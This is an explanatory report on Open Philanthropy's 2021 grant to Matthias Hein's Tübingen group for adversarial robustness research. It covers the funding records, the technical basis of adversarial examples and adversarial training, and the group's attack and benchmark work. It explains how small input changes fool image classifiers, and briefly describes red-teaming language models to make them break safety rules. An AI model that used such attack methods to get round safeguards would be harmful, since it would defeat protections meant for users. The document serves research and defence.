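# Open Philanthropy's grant to Matthias Hein's group in Tübingen for adversarial robustness research

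## The grant and the problem it was meant to address

In February 2021 Open Philanthropy, a funder in San Francisco, recommended a grant of $300,000 over three years to the University of Tübingen in Germany. The money was for Professor Matthias Hein's research on adversarial robustness, which is a machine learning model's ability to stay correct when someone changes its inputs to make it fail. Open Philanthropy described the research "as a means to improve AI safety" and placed the grant in its focus area of potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence, which deals with catastrophic risks. The funder renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

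The grant averages $100,000 a year over its term, but Open Philanthropy published no payment schedule. Its page on the grant consists of two sentences and a short note naming the grant investigators, Catherine Olsson and Daniel Dewey, the staff members who examined the proposed grant. The page has no research plan, milestones or list of expected results, and no budget to show whether the money went to doctoral students, computing time or something else. There is also no later evaluation, although Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists evaluating the impact of grants afterwards among its staff's tasks.

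Olsson and Dewey, the grant's investigators, reviewed the page but did not write it, so someone else chose the phrase about improving AI safety. Staff at the University of Tübingen also reviewed the page before publication. The phrase is good evidence of how Open Philanthropy classified Hein's research, but weaker evidence of what persuaded Olsson and Dewey. The closest substitute for a record of their reasoning is what Open Philanthropy wrote about its other robustness grants.

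The grant was small by the funder's standards, which may be one reason the write-up is short. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists a grant of $38,920,000 in the same focus area in August 2021 to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group in Washington, which is about 130 times what Hein's group received. The lack of any numerical forecast also fits the funder's general method. When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) explained that some goals, such as lowering the probability of catastrophe from bioterrorism, are so hard to measure that a formal cost-effectiveness analysis of each grant is of limited use. In such areas its staff set intermediate goals, compare candidates qualitatively and rank them. A lower probability of catastrophe from AI is just as hard to measure. If Olsson and Dewey worked this way in 2021, their intermediate goal was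 presumably more or better research on robustness, but the page does not specify one.

### Who recommended the money and who paid it

Open Philanthropy "recommended" the grant because it advised donors, and separate legal entities paid out the money. Its main partner was Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017).

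A recommendation from Open Philanthropy to Good Ventures was much closer to a decision than an outside consultant's advice would be. According to Open Philanthropy's *Governance* page, Good Ventures had no employees of its own and relied on Open Philanthropy's staff for research and recommendations. Coefficient Giving's *Who We Are* describes this role as "outsourced foundation staff". Both donors, Tuna and Moskovitz, also sat on Open Philanthropy's two boards, and Tuna chaired them. The governance page mentions a fund that started in 2025, so it describes the organisation about four years after the grant, and details may have differed in 2021.

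Good Ventures published its own page on the Tübingen grant, giving the same amount, term and purpose as Open Philanthropy's page in almost the same words. Good Ventures therefore probably paid for the grant, but neither page names the payer, and several entities, including donor-advised funds, paid for grants that Open Philanthropy recommended. Because the wording is so similar, the Good Ventures page adds little independent evidence that the grant went ahead. Hein's group gives better evidence on its University of Tübingen website, where it acknowledges Open Philanthropy's support for its research, though without an amount or a date.

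Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. In its press release, it attributed the change to its growing work for donors other than Good Ventures. It also turned its programmes into funds that several donors can join. A three-year grant from February 2021 would have ended in early 2024, before the name changed.

### The date of the grant

The February 2021 date comes from a third-party copy of the funder's grants data. Saved copies of the Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures pages on the grant don't include the award date, although Good Ventures' database has a column for it.

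One way to check how far to trust the third party is to compare its date for a similar grant with the funder's own. Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research* lists an award date of August 2021. Longterm Wiki's page of the same title, which reproduces the grants data, lists the same month, so the copying was accurate in at least that case.

An Open Philanthropy email newsletter from 15 July 2021 offers a looser check on the date. It lists grants announced in April, May and June, including one to the University of Tübingen for research on robustness. The newsletter does not name the researcher, so the item could instead refer to the $590,000 Open Philanthropy recommended for Wieland Brendel's robustness research at the same university. If it does refer to Hein's grant, the announcement came two to four months after a February award, which is a plausible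 delay. Open Philanthropy was also already supporting this kind of research that winter, as it dates its first grant for adversarial robustness at the University of California, Santa Cruz, to January 2021. These dates are consistent with February 2021, but the third-party copy remains the only direct source for the month.

### Matthias Hein

Hein is Bosch endowed Professor of Machine Learning at the University of Tübingen, where he coordinates the international master's programme in the subject. The university's *Matthias Hein* page lists his main research interests as making machine learning systems robust, safe and explainable, and providing theoretical foundations for machine learning, especially deep learning. He has held a European Research Council Starting Grant and won the German Pattern Recognition Award and best paper awards at three machine learning conferences. He was already an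 established specialist in robustness before the Open Philanthropy grant, and in 2020 his group had published AutoAttack, a set of automated attacks for testing how robust a model is.

Open Philanthropy was one of several funders of the group. The German Research Foundation (DFG) has supported a project of Hein's since 2021. DFG's *Towards everywhere reliable classification* describes the project as a joint approach to adversarial robustness and to detecting inputs unlike a model's training data. The Carl Zeiss Foundation funds an initiative on safe machine learning in healthcare that includes the group, and Schmidt Sciences' *Matthias Hein* page lists him in its programme on the science of trustworthy AI. Because these sources of funding overlap, a paper's topic alone does not show which funder paid for it.

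### Adversarial examples

An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each pixel, and outputs a label such as "cat". An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. Typically, a person sees no difference between the original photograph and the altered one, but the model's label changes, for example from "cat" to "lorry".

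These failures, called adversarial examples, come from a deliberate search, unlike ordinary mistakes such as confusing two similar breeds of dog or misclassifying a blurred photograph. An attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would push the model towards a mistake. The attacker then changes every value slightly in that direction. Each change has little effect by itself, but the effects add up.

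A model's accuracy on normal pictures is a poor guide to how it will perform against an attacker, because a model can classify almost every photograph in a test set correctly and still misclassify almost every altered version of those photographs.

### Threat models and robust accuracy

Any model will fail if the attacker can change the input without limit, for instance by replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a lorry. Researchers therefore begin with a threat model, a statement of which changes the attacker is allowed to make. A common one for images puts the same cap on the change to every number. Write x for the original input, d for the change and ε (epsilon) for the cap. The threat model is then the set of all changes d that satisfy

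|dⱼ| ≤ ε for every component j,

where dⱼ is the change to the j-th number in the picture. The attacker may change all the numbers at once, each in either direction, as long as none moves by more than ε.

Researchers often set ε to 8/255. Digital images usually store each colour at each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to between 0 and 1. A cap of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker make each colour at each pixel up to eight steps brighter or darker, about 3% of the full range.

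The definition is precise but narrow. Rotating the picture by a few degrees barely alters it for a human viewer, but it changes many pixels by far more than eight steps, so this threat model excludes it. The model excludes a small, brightly coloured sticker on the photographed object for the same reason. A classifier can hold up well against every change within the cap and still fail against a rotation or a sticker.

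Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still labels correctly under the worst allowed change that the tests can find. Ideally, an input would count as a success only if the model labeled it correctly under every allowed change. Most large models can't be tested this way because there are far too many possible changes to try. Researchers instead run attacks that search for a harmful change, and they count an input as a success if the attacks find none.

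As a result, a measured robust accuracy can be too high but not too low. Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 unaltered test pictures correctly, and an attack then finds changes that make it mislabel 350 of those 900. The measured robust accuracy is 55%. If a better attack makes the model mislabel another 150, the figure drops to 40% even though the model is the same, because the first attack was too weak to find those errors.

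Weak attacks have been a serious problem in this field. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, a paper from Brendel's group, proposes a test to detect them. The researchers slightly modify a model so that every test input is certain to have an adversarial example, then run the attack on the modified model. An attack that doesn't find these examples fails the test. The researchers applied the test to 13 published defences, and for 11 of them the attack used in the original evaluation failed. Stronger attacks, which did break those defences, passed. Readers therefore need a description of the attack used before they can give a robust accuracy figure much weight.

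### A worked example

A very simple model can show how tiny changes add up to a wrong answer. Suppose it takes in 1,000 numbers, multiplies each by a fixed weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the results. A total above zero means "cat" and a total below zero means "not a cat". For one photograph of a cat, the total is +0.20, so the model labels it correctly.

Now let an attacker change each number by up to 8/255, or about 0.031. To push the score down as far as possible, the attacker lowers every number that has a positive weight and raises every number that has a negative one. (This assumes that no number is already so close to 0 or 1 that it lacks room to move.) Each change takes 0.01 × 8/255 off the score, which is only about 0.0003. Over all 1,000 numbers the total is

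1,000 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.31.

The score falls from +0.20 to about −0.11, and the label flips to "not a cat".

Random changes of the same size would do almost nothing. If the attacker tossed a coin to decide whether to raise or lower each number, most of the effects would cancel out, and the typical shift would be about √1,000 × 0.0003, or 0.01, a twentieth of what it takes to flip the label. This is why a model can cope well with random noise and still be easy to attack. When the weights are equal in size, the gap widens with the size of the picture, because the worst-case shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs and the random shift only with its square root. The worst case is about 32 times the typical random shift with 1,000 inputs, and about 388 times with the 150,528 inputs of a 224 by 224 pixel colour image.

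The weakness arises because the label depends only on the sum of the contributions from the 1,000 inputs. Each contribution is at most 0.01 in size, and many may be far larger than 0.0003, but the positive and negative ones partly cancel, leaving the original score of +0.20. That averages 0.0002 per input, less than the 0.0003 per input that the attacker can take away.

Modern image classifiers are deep neural networks, whose output is not a weighted sum, but over very small changes they often behave enough like one for the same approach to work. The attacker calculates the harmful direction for each number, takes a small step that way, and repeats, trimming the total change whenever it exceeds the cap.

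### Adversarial training

The most direct remedy is to let the model practise on inputs of this kind. Adversarial training means training a model on inputs altered to make it fail, so that it learns to resist them. Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights to make its average loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are, as small as possible on the training data. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each original input with the largest loss the attacker could cause. For n training inputs xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, and with θ (theta) standing for all of the model's weights, the aim is to

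minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ max L(θ, xᵢ + d, yᵢ),

where L is the loss and the maximum runs over all changes d with every component at most ε in size. The two parts pull against each other. The maximum stands for the attacker, who picks the worst allowed change for each input, and the minimum stands for the developer, who picks weights that keep even those worst cases under control.

In practice, the computer takes a batch of training pictures, runs a short attack on each, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures. It repeats this throughout training. The attacks add a lot of computation. If each attack takes ten steps, each adjustment of the weights needs roughly eleven rounds of calculation, compared with one in ordinary training.

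For the simple model above, the worst allowed change lowers a cat picture's score by ε times the sum of the sizes of the weights, so adversarial training favours models with a smaller sum. Suppose a second model puts a weight of 0.02 on 100 of the inputs and zero on the other 900. The attacker can shift its score by at most 100 × 0.02 × 8/255, or about 0.06, so a picture that starts at +0.20 ends at about +0.14 and keeps its label. However, the second model doesn't use any information in the other 900 inputs, so it may make more mistakes on unaltered pictures.

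Adversarial training is also limited by its threat model. The developer must choose the set of allowed changes in advance, and the training prepares the model for those changes, but a real attacker can choose others. Hein's project for the German Research Foundation (DFG), which began in the same year as the Open Philanthropy grant, starts from this problem. According to the abstract published by the DFG, progress on robustness to changes outside the training threat model seems possible only by going beyond the classical approach, and researchers have been wrong to treat adversarial robustness separately from the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

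## Funding records: Open Philanthropy's other grants for robustness research

Hein's grant was one of at least twelve that Open Philanthropy recommended in 2021 for academic research on robustness. The twelve add up to $5,374,413, and Hein's $300,000 was about 5.6% of that. Open Philanthropy later recommended at least four more, bringing the total for the sixteen to $6,606,648.

Most of Open Philanthropy's pages on these grants give an amount and a length but no date. Open Philanthropy dated Cihang Xie's first grant to January 2021 and Aditi Raghunathan's to August 2021 when it announced their second grants. Good Ventures lists award dates for Robin Jia's grant and, in *Arizona State University — Adversarial Robustness Research*, for Chaowei Xiao's. The other dates come from the grants data. In the table below, a dash marks an unconfirmed length.

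| Researcher | University | Amount | Length | Date | Source of amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cihang Xie | UC Santa Cruz | $265,000 | 3 years | January 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
| Aleksander Madry | MIT | $1,430,000 | 3 years | February 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
| David Wagner | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | 3 years | February 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
| Dawn Song | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | 3 years | February 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
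| Matthias Hein | Tübingen | $300,000 | 3 years | February 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
| Wieland Brendel | Tübingen | $590,000 | 3 years | February 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | 3 years | 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
| Robin Jia | Southern California | $320,000 | 3 years | August 2021 | Good Ventures |
| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | $330,792 | 3 years | 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
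| Shibani Santurkar | Stanford | $330,792 | — | 2021 | Grants data |
| Aditi Raghunathan | UC Berkeley | $87,829 | — | August 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
| Ludwig Schmidt | Washington | $730,000 | 3 years | 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
| Aditi Raghunathan | Carnegie Mellon | $343,235 | 3 years | 2022 | Open Philanthropy |
| Chaowei Xiao | Arizona State | $200,000 | 3 years | August 2022 | Good Ventures |
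| Matthias Bethge | Tübingen | $575,000 | — | 2023 | Open Philanthropy |
| Cihang Xie | UC Santa Cruz | $114,000 | — | After January 2021 | Open Philanthropy |

Open Philanthropy filed Bethge's grant under "University of Tuebingen" and the grants to Hein and Brendel under "University of Tübingen", so a search for the second spelling finds only $890,000 of the three grants' $1,465,000 total. That total is slightly more than MIT received for Madry's research. Xie and Raghunathan each received a second grant. The "University of Tübingen" listing shows no second grant to Hein, but it would not include one filed under the other spelling.

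The amounts are awards, which a university may spend slowly. When Xiao moved from Arizona State to the University of Wisconsin-Madison, Good Ventures reported in March 2024 that $180,707 of the $200,000 remained. Arizona State had used less than a tenth of the grant in the 19 months since the award. Hein's group could likewise have spent some of its money after the nominal end of its grant in early 2024. Open Philanthropy also revised the figure for Raghunathan's first grant in July 2023, which slightly affects the total for 2021.

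### The size of Hein's grant

Hein's grant was the smallest of the five dated February 2021. The five totaled $2,980,000, of which Madry's grant made up almost half and Hein's about a tenth. Madry's grant was unusually large. Seven of the twelve grants in 2021 were between $300,000 and $331,000, with Hein's at the bottom of that range.

Hein's group may have received as much for research as some of the groups with larger grants. Universities often add a charge for indirect costs, such as buildings and administration, to a project's direct costs. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) limits that charge to 10% of direct costs. Wagner, Song and Kolter each received $330,000, which is $300,000 plus 10%, and Madry received $1,430,000, which is $1,300,000 plus 10%. If Open Philanthropy applied the same limit in 2021, and Tübingen charged no indirect costs, then Hein, Wagner, Song and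 Kolter all had $300,000 for research. None of their grant pages includes a budget that could confirm this, but the matching amounts make the $30,000 difference weak evidence that Open Philanthropy had a lower opinion of Hein's work.

Open Philanthropy recommended Xie's second grant, of $114,000, for the salaries and other costs of two graduate students, or $57,000 each. If that covered one year, Hein's average of $100,000 a year would have paid for a little under two students at the same rate. But costs in Germany differ from those in California, and Hein may have spent the money on something else.

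### Established professors and early-career researchers

Open Philanthropy described its 2021 grants to Xie, Brendel, Jia, Tsipras and Schmidt as support for "early-career" research. For its 2021 grants to Madry, Wagner, Song, Hein and Kolter, it called each recipient a professor and did not use that label. It called Raghunathan's first grant postdoctoral.

| Group | Grants | Total | Average | Median |
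|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 5 | $2,720,000 | $544,000 | $330,000 |
| "Early-career" | 5 | $2,235,792 | $447,158 | $330,792 |

The professors' average is higher only because of Madry's grant. Without it, the average falls to $322,500, well below that of the early-career group, so senior researchers did not generally receive more money. At Tübingen, Brendel received almost twice as much as Hein. This may be because a researcher starting a group has more to pay for, while Hein already held an endowed chair, but Open Philanthropy did not explain either amount.

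Catherine Olsson and Daniel Dewey investigated the February grants to professors Madry, Wagner, Song and Hein. Olsson and Nick Beckstead investigated the early-career grants to Brendel and Xie. Open Philanthropy may have run the two kinds of grant as separate efforts that winter. The later grants don't follow this division, since Olsson alone is named for both Kolter, a professor, and Tsipras, an early-career researcher.

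Olsson, who also wrote an essay on why adversarial examples matter, investigated at least eight of the twelve grants. Hein's grant was therefore probably part of a coordinated set and did not depend on a case made for Hein alone. The grant pages support this view, since at least eleven of those for 2021 grants use the phrase "as a means to improve AI safety", with only small changes to the description of the research. Because the phrase is standard text, it does not show what Olsson and Dewey thought was special about Hein's research.

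### Reasons Open Philanthropy gave elsewhere

Open Philanthropy gave fuller reasons for an earlier gift of $100,000 to Stanford University, which funded research on machine learning security led by Professor Dan Boneh and his then doctoral student Florian Tramèr. Such research examines how badly a trained model can perform in the worst case. Open Philanthropy considered it a promising way to ensure that models are "doing the right thing" in a way that generalises. A model can score well on ordinary test pictures by relying on patterns that happen to accompany the right answer, and searching for the worst case can expose this.

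The funder said it made the gift mainly because it thought Tramèr was a very strong student already doing excellent work, and because it expected excellent work on machine learning security to be very important for AI safety. It also expected more money for relevant areas to move the field in a direction that suited its aim of reducing risks from advanced AI, and called the gift "a small nudge in that direction".

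These reasons may also apply to Hein's grant, though this is an inference. Dewey investigated both grants, and adversarial robustness is a central topic in machine learning security. Open Philanthropy also supported robustness research at eight universities that year, which is consistent with hoping to influence a field. Its judgement of Tramèr as an individual cannot be applied to Hein. The investigators had plenty of Hein's earlier work to assess, including AutoAttack, but they published no assessment.

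Open Philanthropy made a second statement on the page for its AI Fellowship, a programme for doctoral students. It described the research it thought most likely to matter for AI alignment, which it defined as making sure that AI systems reliably pursue their designers' aims, including when the systems are far more capable than the designers. To identify this research, it imagined that developers build very powerful systems with the general methods already in use. It then considered how those methods might fail to produce aligned systems, and which research would make such failures less likely.

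Many of the topics that came out of this exercise fell into three categories. Reward learning is about teaching a system a goal that is too complex to write down, and interpretability is about understanding how a trained model works inside. The third category, reliability, includes adversarial robustness. Developers train a model to do well on one distribution of data, but in use it will probably encounter situations unlike that data, or inputs designed to manipulate it, and its performance on them may be arbitrarily poor. Open Philanthropy thought such failures could be especially harmful if they caused a system to learn the wrong objective.

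This argument links research on image classifiers to catastrophic risk. Image classifiers are a simple case for studying why trained models fail on inputs outside their training data, so the argument does not depend on anyone attacking one. Hein's project for the DFG, which combines adversarial robustness with the detection of unfamiliar inputs, covers both parts of the reliability category. Jia's grant does too. Good Ventures describes it as support for research on adversarial robustness and "out-of-distribution generalization", meaning performance on data unlike the training data.

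The fellowship page is imperfect evidence of what Open Philanthropy thought in February 2021. It mentions Anthropic, an AI company that was not announced until May 2021, so at least this version is later than Hein's grant. Open Philanthropy also wrote the list for students looking for a topic, using suggestions from its technical advisers and other researchers, and warned that the list was not exhaustive. The page can show why robustness counted as relevant, but not how the funder ranked it against reward learning or interpretability.

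Open Philanthropy's early strategy helps to explain why it funded so many academic groups. Berger and Oehlsen later recalled, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, that there were few obvious ways to improve the outcome of advanced AI when the funder entered the field in 2015. It therefore supported academic research, new institutions and the training of specialists, and gave grantees substantial freedom. Many grantees disagreed with one another about what the risks were, which the funder saw as an advantage. Hein would not have needed to share Open Philanthropy's views on catastrophic risk to receive its support.

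### The move to language models

In 2025, Open Philanthropy called for technical AI safety proposals in 21 research areas, expecting to spend about $40 million over five months. Five of the areas came under adversarial machine learning, which Open Philanthropy now defined around large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In this research, a "blue team" tries to make a system follow a set of safety rules very reliably, and a "red team" searches for cases in which it breaks them.

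Robustness research on language models also searches for the worst case, but the failures are different from those in research on images. An attack on an image classifier produces a wrong label, while an attack on a language model might use a cleverly worded request to get help with building a bomb. Someone attacking a language model can write almost anything, so there is no obvious equivalent of the 8/255 cap on the change to each pixel value.

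Open Philanthropy was especially eager to fund alternatives to adversarial training, the main defence developed for image classifiers. In *TAIS RFP* (2025), its guide to 21 research areas, the funder judged that adversarial training generalises poorly on language models and makes them less capable overall. Adversarial training depends on a thorough search for every type of input that causes bad behaviour, and the funder added that this search may eventually become infeasible.

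Latent adversarial training is one of the alternatives in the guide. A neural network computes its answer in steps, and the numbers it produces along the way are called activations. Ordinary adversarial training changes the model's input, while latent adversarial training looks for changes to the activations that lead to bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well despite them. Researchers therefore do not have to find the words that would trigger the behaviour.

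Researchers using this method on language models must choose which changes to allow, a problem that also limits adversarial training on images. They usually search only within a small distance, again called ε, of activations they have already seen. Open Philanthropy pointed out that an input that triggers rare and extreme behaviour may produce activations much further away. A larger ε would cover more of these, but it could also include activations that no real input would produce. Open Philanthropy suggested projects that replace the fixed distance with a region shaped by how activations vary, for example one that extends further in directions where they vary a lot.

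Open Philanthropy also focused on a narrower set of failures in its 2025 guide. For research on inputs that make language models break their rules, it wanted cases in which a model competently pursues a harmful goal. It excluded mistakes and misunderstandings, which it expected to become rarer as developers make models more capable. A classifier that labels a cat as a lorry makes this kind of mistake. Open Philanthropy was also more interested in accidental rule violations than in those caused by a deliberate attacker. This is a clear change of emphasis from the Stanford gift, where it had treated security research as very important for AI safety in its own right.

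The guide does not mention image classifiers, but work on them was not strictly excluded, because Open Philanthropy accepted projects with insights that could plausibly transfer to language models. The guide includes theories of adversarial robustness under research into why neural networks generalise well in some cases and badly in others. Open Philanthropy required that these theories, too, could feasibly apply to systems such as language models. In 2025 a proposal for work on image classifiers would have needed an explicit argument for its relevance, which the public page on Hein's grant does not contain.

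This does not mean that the funder now considered its 2021 grants mistakes, since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and language models had become far more capable by 2025. Open Philanthropy also acknowledged that its list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew well. It still valued robustness for another purpose, as Berger and Oehlsen included adversarial robustness research among the ways to keep users from accessing dangerous capabilities.

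### The growth of AI safety funding

The funder's spending on AI safety grew quickly as its priorities changed. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), its grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. The 2025 figure is about 29 times the total for the twelve robustness grants of 2021, but technical AI safety includes much more than robustness, so the figures don't show whether spending on robustness alone rose or fell.

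Funding for a broader category, which also includes security and efforts to bring more people into the field, was $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The funder committed another $352 million in August 2026 and projected more than $1 billion for the year. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation, Resolution, is more than 500 times the size of Hein's.

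The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), an outside digest of funders in the field, estimates Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants in 2025 at about $400 million, somewhat more than the funder's own figure of $351 million. Its compiler added up public grants from two of the funder's programmes, so the estimate may cover a different range of work and leaves out any grants that were never made public. The bulletin also projects about $1 billion for 2026.

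## Published research: what Hein's group did during and after the grant

Hein's group credits Open Philanthropy on its University of Tübingen website but does not list the projects the funder supported. Hein and his co-authors thanked Open Philanthropy in the acknowledgements of four of six robustness papers released between 2021 and 2025.

The earliest of the four, *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023), looks for better ways to train robust image classifiers. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) deals with models that label every pixel of an image. The other two concern vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Schlarmann and Hein, 2023) examines how easily small changes to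 an image mislead such a model, and *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence.

The two papers with no acknowledgment of Open Philanthropy come from the start and end of the period. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lₚ-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, trained classifiers to resist several types of change at once. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, a joint project with the Swiss university EPFL, extended the group's work on images to text.

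| Paper | First released | Thanks Open Philanthropy | Other support acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and Hein | May 2021 | No | German research ministry, DFG |
| Singh and colleagues | March 2023 | Yes | DFG, Max Planck research school |
| Croce and colleagues | June 2023 | Yes | DFG, Max Planck research school, Center for AI Safety |
| Schlarmann and Hein | August 2023 | Yes | DFG, Max Planck research school |
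| Schlarmann and colleagues | February 2024 | Yes | DFG, Max Planck research school, Center for AI Safety |
| Abad Rocamora and colleagues | June 2025 | No | DFG, Max Planck research school, Swiss funders, US Army Research Office |

The group published other papers in these years, so four is a minimum. All four appeared in the last year of the grant's nominal term. Papers usually come out months after the work on them begins, so these dates don't show that the group spent much of the money late, though it may have.

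### Other funders of the same work

Each of the four papers had several funders, so none can be credited to the grant alone. The acknowledgements in three of them also list project 464101476, Hein's DFG project on robustness. According to the University of Tübingen's *Auf dem Weg zu einer überall verlässlichen Klassifizierung*, the project ran from 16 June 2021 to 15 June 2024. It covered the same subject as the Open Philanthropy grant for most of the same period.

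The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, provided computing power for two of the papers. A Max Planck doctoral school supported Naman Deep Singh and Christian Schlarmann, the doctoral students who did much of the work. If that support included their salaries, Open Philanthropy's money may have gone to something else, but the acknowledgements do not list what each funder paid for.

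In a 2025 paper, Abad Rocamora and colleagues, including Schlarmann, Singh and Hein, thanked the DFG project, which had ended a year earlier, but not Open Philanthropy. This is weak evidence that the group was no longer using the grant for this line of research.

The grant supported an existing research programme with mostly German funding, and no public record shows which experiments the group would have dropped without the grant.

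### AutoAttack and RobustBench

The group's best-known contribution from before the grant is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Croce and Hein introduced it in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). Researchers used to choose and tune their own attacks when they tested a new defence, and those attacks could be too weak.

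Two of the four attacks change the image step by step in the direction that increases the model's error, which they measure differently. A third looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and needs only the model's outputs, so it can work on models whose internal calculations mislead the other attacks. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model labels it correctly under all four.

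The combination is stronger than the best single attack because different attacks succeed on different images. Suppose two attacks each fool a model on 300 of 1,000 images, and 200 of these are the same. Together they fool it on 400. Croce and Hein also found models on which some of the attacks failed badly, but at least one always worked well.

Hein's group ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from published papers. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than originally reported, often by more than ten percentage points, which meant that much of the apparent progress on robustness had come from weak tests.

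AutoAttack's settings are fixed, so it also allows fair comparisons between models. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) used it as the basis for a public ranking, which Hein's group helps to maintain. However, a fixed test can miss flaws in some unusual defences, which fail only against attacks designed specifically for them.

RobustBench was still the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness in July 2026, according to *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much ordinary accuracy models lose when they are made robust. RobustBench ranks only robust models, so its users cannot see how much less accurate those models are than ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* adds that comparison. The most recent robust models come closer to the accuracy of ordinary models than early ones did, but the gap remains substantial, especially on harder image sets such as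 CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

### Several threat models at once

A high place in such a ranking applies to one threat model, and Croce and Hein showed in 2021 that a classifier that ranks high under one can be much less robust under another. One of the most robust classifiers then available for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, had a robust accuracy of 65.6% when no pixel value could change by more than 8/255. Its robust accuracy fell to 8.1% when they instead capped the sum of all the changes, which lets an attacker alter a few pixels a great deal.

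They wanted classifiers to resist three types of change d at once:

- largest change: max |dⱼ| ≤ 8/255
- root of the summed squares: √(Σ dⱼ²) ≤ 0.5
- sum of the changes: Σ |dⱼ| ≤ 12

Training against all three usually takes two to three times as much computation as ordinary adversarial training. Croce and Hein trained against only the first and last, relying on a geometric argument that is exact for linear models. A linear model's score for a mixture of two changes is the same mixture of its scores for each, so if neither change flips the label, no mixture of them does. For CIFAR-10, these mixtures include every change whose root of summed squares is at most about 0.6, which covers the required 0.5. Neural networks are not linear, but the experiments suggested that the result holds approximately for them too.

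After three extra passes through the training data, the classifier's accuracy under the worst of all three types of change rose from 8.1% to 51.2%. Its robust accuracy under the original 8/255 cap fell from 65.6% to 54.3%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, one classifier's accuracy under the worst of three similar threat models rose from 2.7% to 26.7%, while its ordinary accuracy fell from 72.8% to 68.0%.

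The method also helped against some changes outside all three threat models, such as stickers and artificial fog. In a test of eight such attacks, average robust accuracy was 40.4%, compared with 30.5% for a model trained only under the 8/255 cap. But the classifier got only 15.9% of images right under all eight attacks, so an attacker who could choose among them could still fool it easily.

### Better training on ImageNet

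Singh and colleagues again trained against a single threat model, with a cap of 4/255, but used larger and more realistic images from ImageNet. Most earlier work on improving adversarial training had used small images such as those in CIFAR-10. The team compared several neural network designs and changed the training procedure one step at a time. They measured robustness with AutoAttack on RobustBench's selection of 5,000 images.

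The results for their best small model were:

| Training procedure, each row adding to the last | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights, 50 passes through the data | 64.2% | 37.6% |
| Start from a model with ordinary training | 69.1% | 42.2% |
| Distort and mix the training images heavily | 69.1% | 47.5% |
| 300 passes through the data | 72.7% | 49.5% |
| Three attack steps per image instead of two | 72.7% | 50.2% |

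The best earlier model of similar size had 44.4% robust accuracy and 71.6% ordinary accuracy, so the new one was better on both. Among large models, the record for robust accuracy rose from 53.5% to 56.3%, but the new record holder's ordinary accuracy was 75.2%, down from 76.6% for the previous one. Both comparisons are between robust models, so they don't show how much accuracy any of the models lost by being robust.

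The figures also depend heavily on the cap. One of the large models correctly labelled 75.9% of unaltered images, 56.1% of images altered within the 4/255 cap used in training, and 30.4% of those altered within a cap of 8/255. Doubling the cap cut the number of correct answers by almost half, though the changes may still be hard for a person to see.

The first layers of many modern networks cut an image into separate square patches. Singh and colleagues made a small design change, replacing these layers with ones that process overlapping regions. In the small model, this raised robust accuracy by only about one point under the training cap, but unexpectedly raised it by about ten points under each of two threat models not used in training. They could not explain the difference in gains.

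### Labelling every pixel

Robust ImageNet classifiers were useful starting points for other tasks. Croce and colleagues used them for semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns every pixel to a class such as "road" or "sky". An attacker trying to ruin the whole result has to change the labels of at least 100,000 pixels at once.

Standard attacks do this badly. They usually try to increase the model's total error, and misclassified pixels have the most influence on the next step, so the attack keeps increasing the error on those pixels instead of changing the ones that are still right. Croce and colleagues designed three attacks that reduce or remove the influence of misclassified pixels, and took the worst result from the three.

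Their new attacks defeated an earlier defence that had seemed robust in its original evaluation. The defence labelled 92.8% of pixels correctly on unaltered images from Pascal VOC, a standard collection of photographs. The attacks reduced its accuracy to 0.2% under a cap of 2/255 and to 0.0% under a cap of 8/255.

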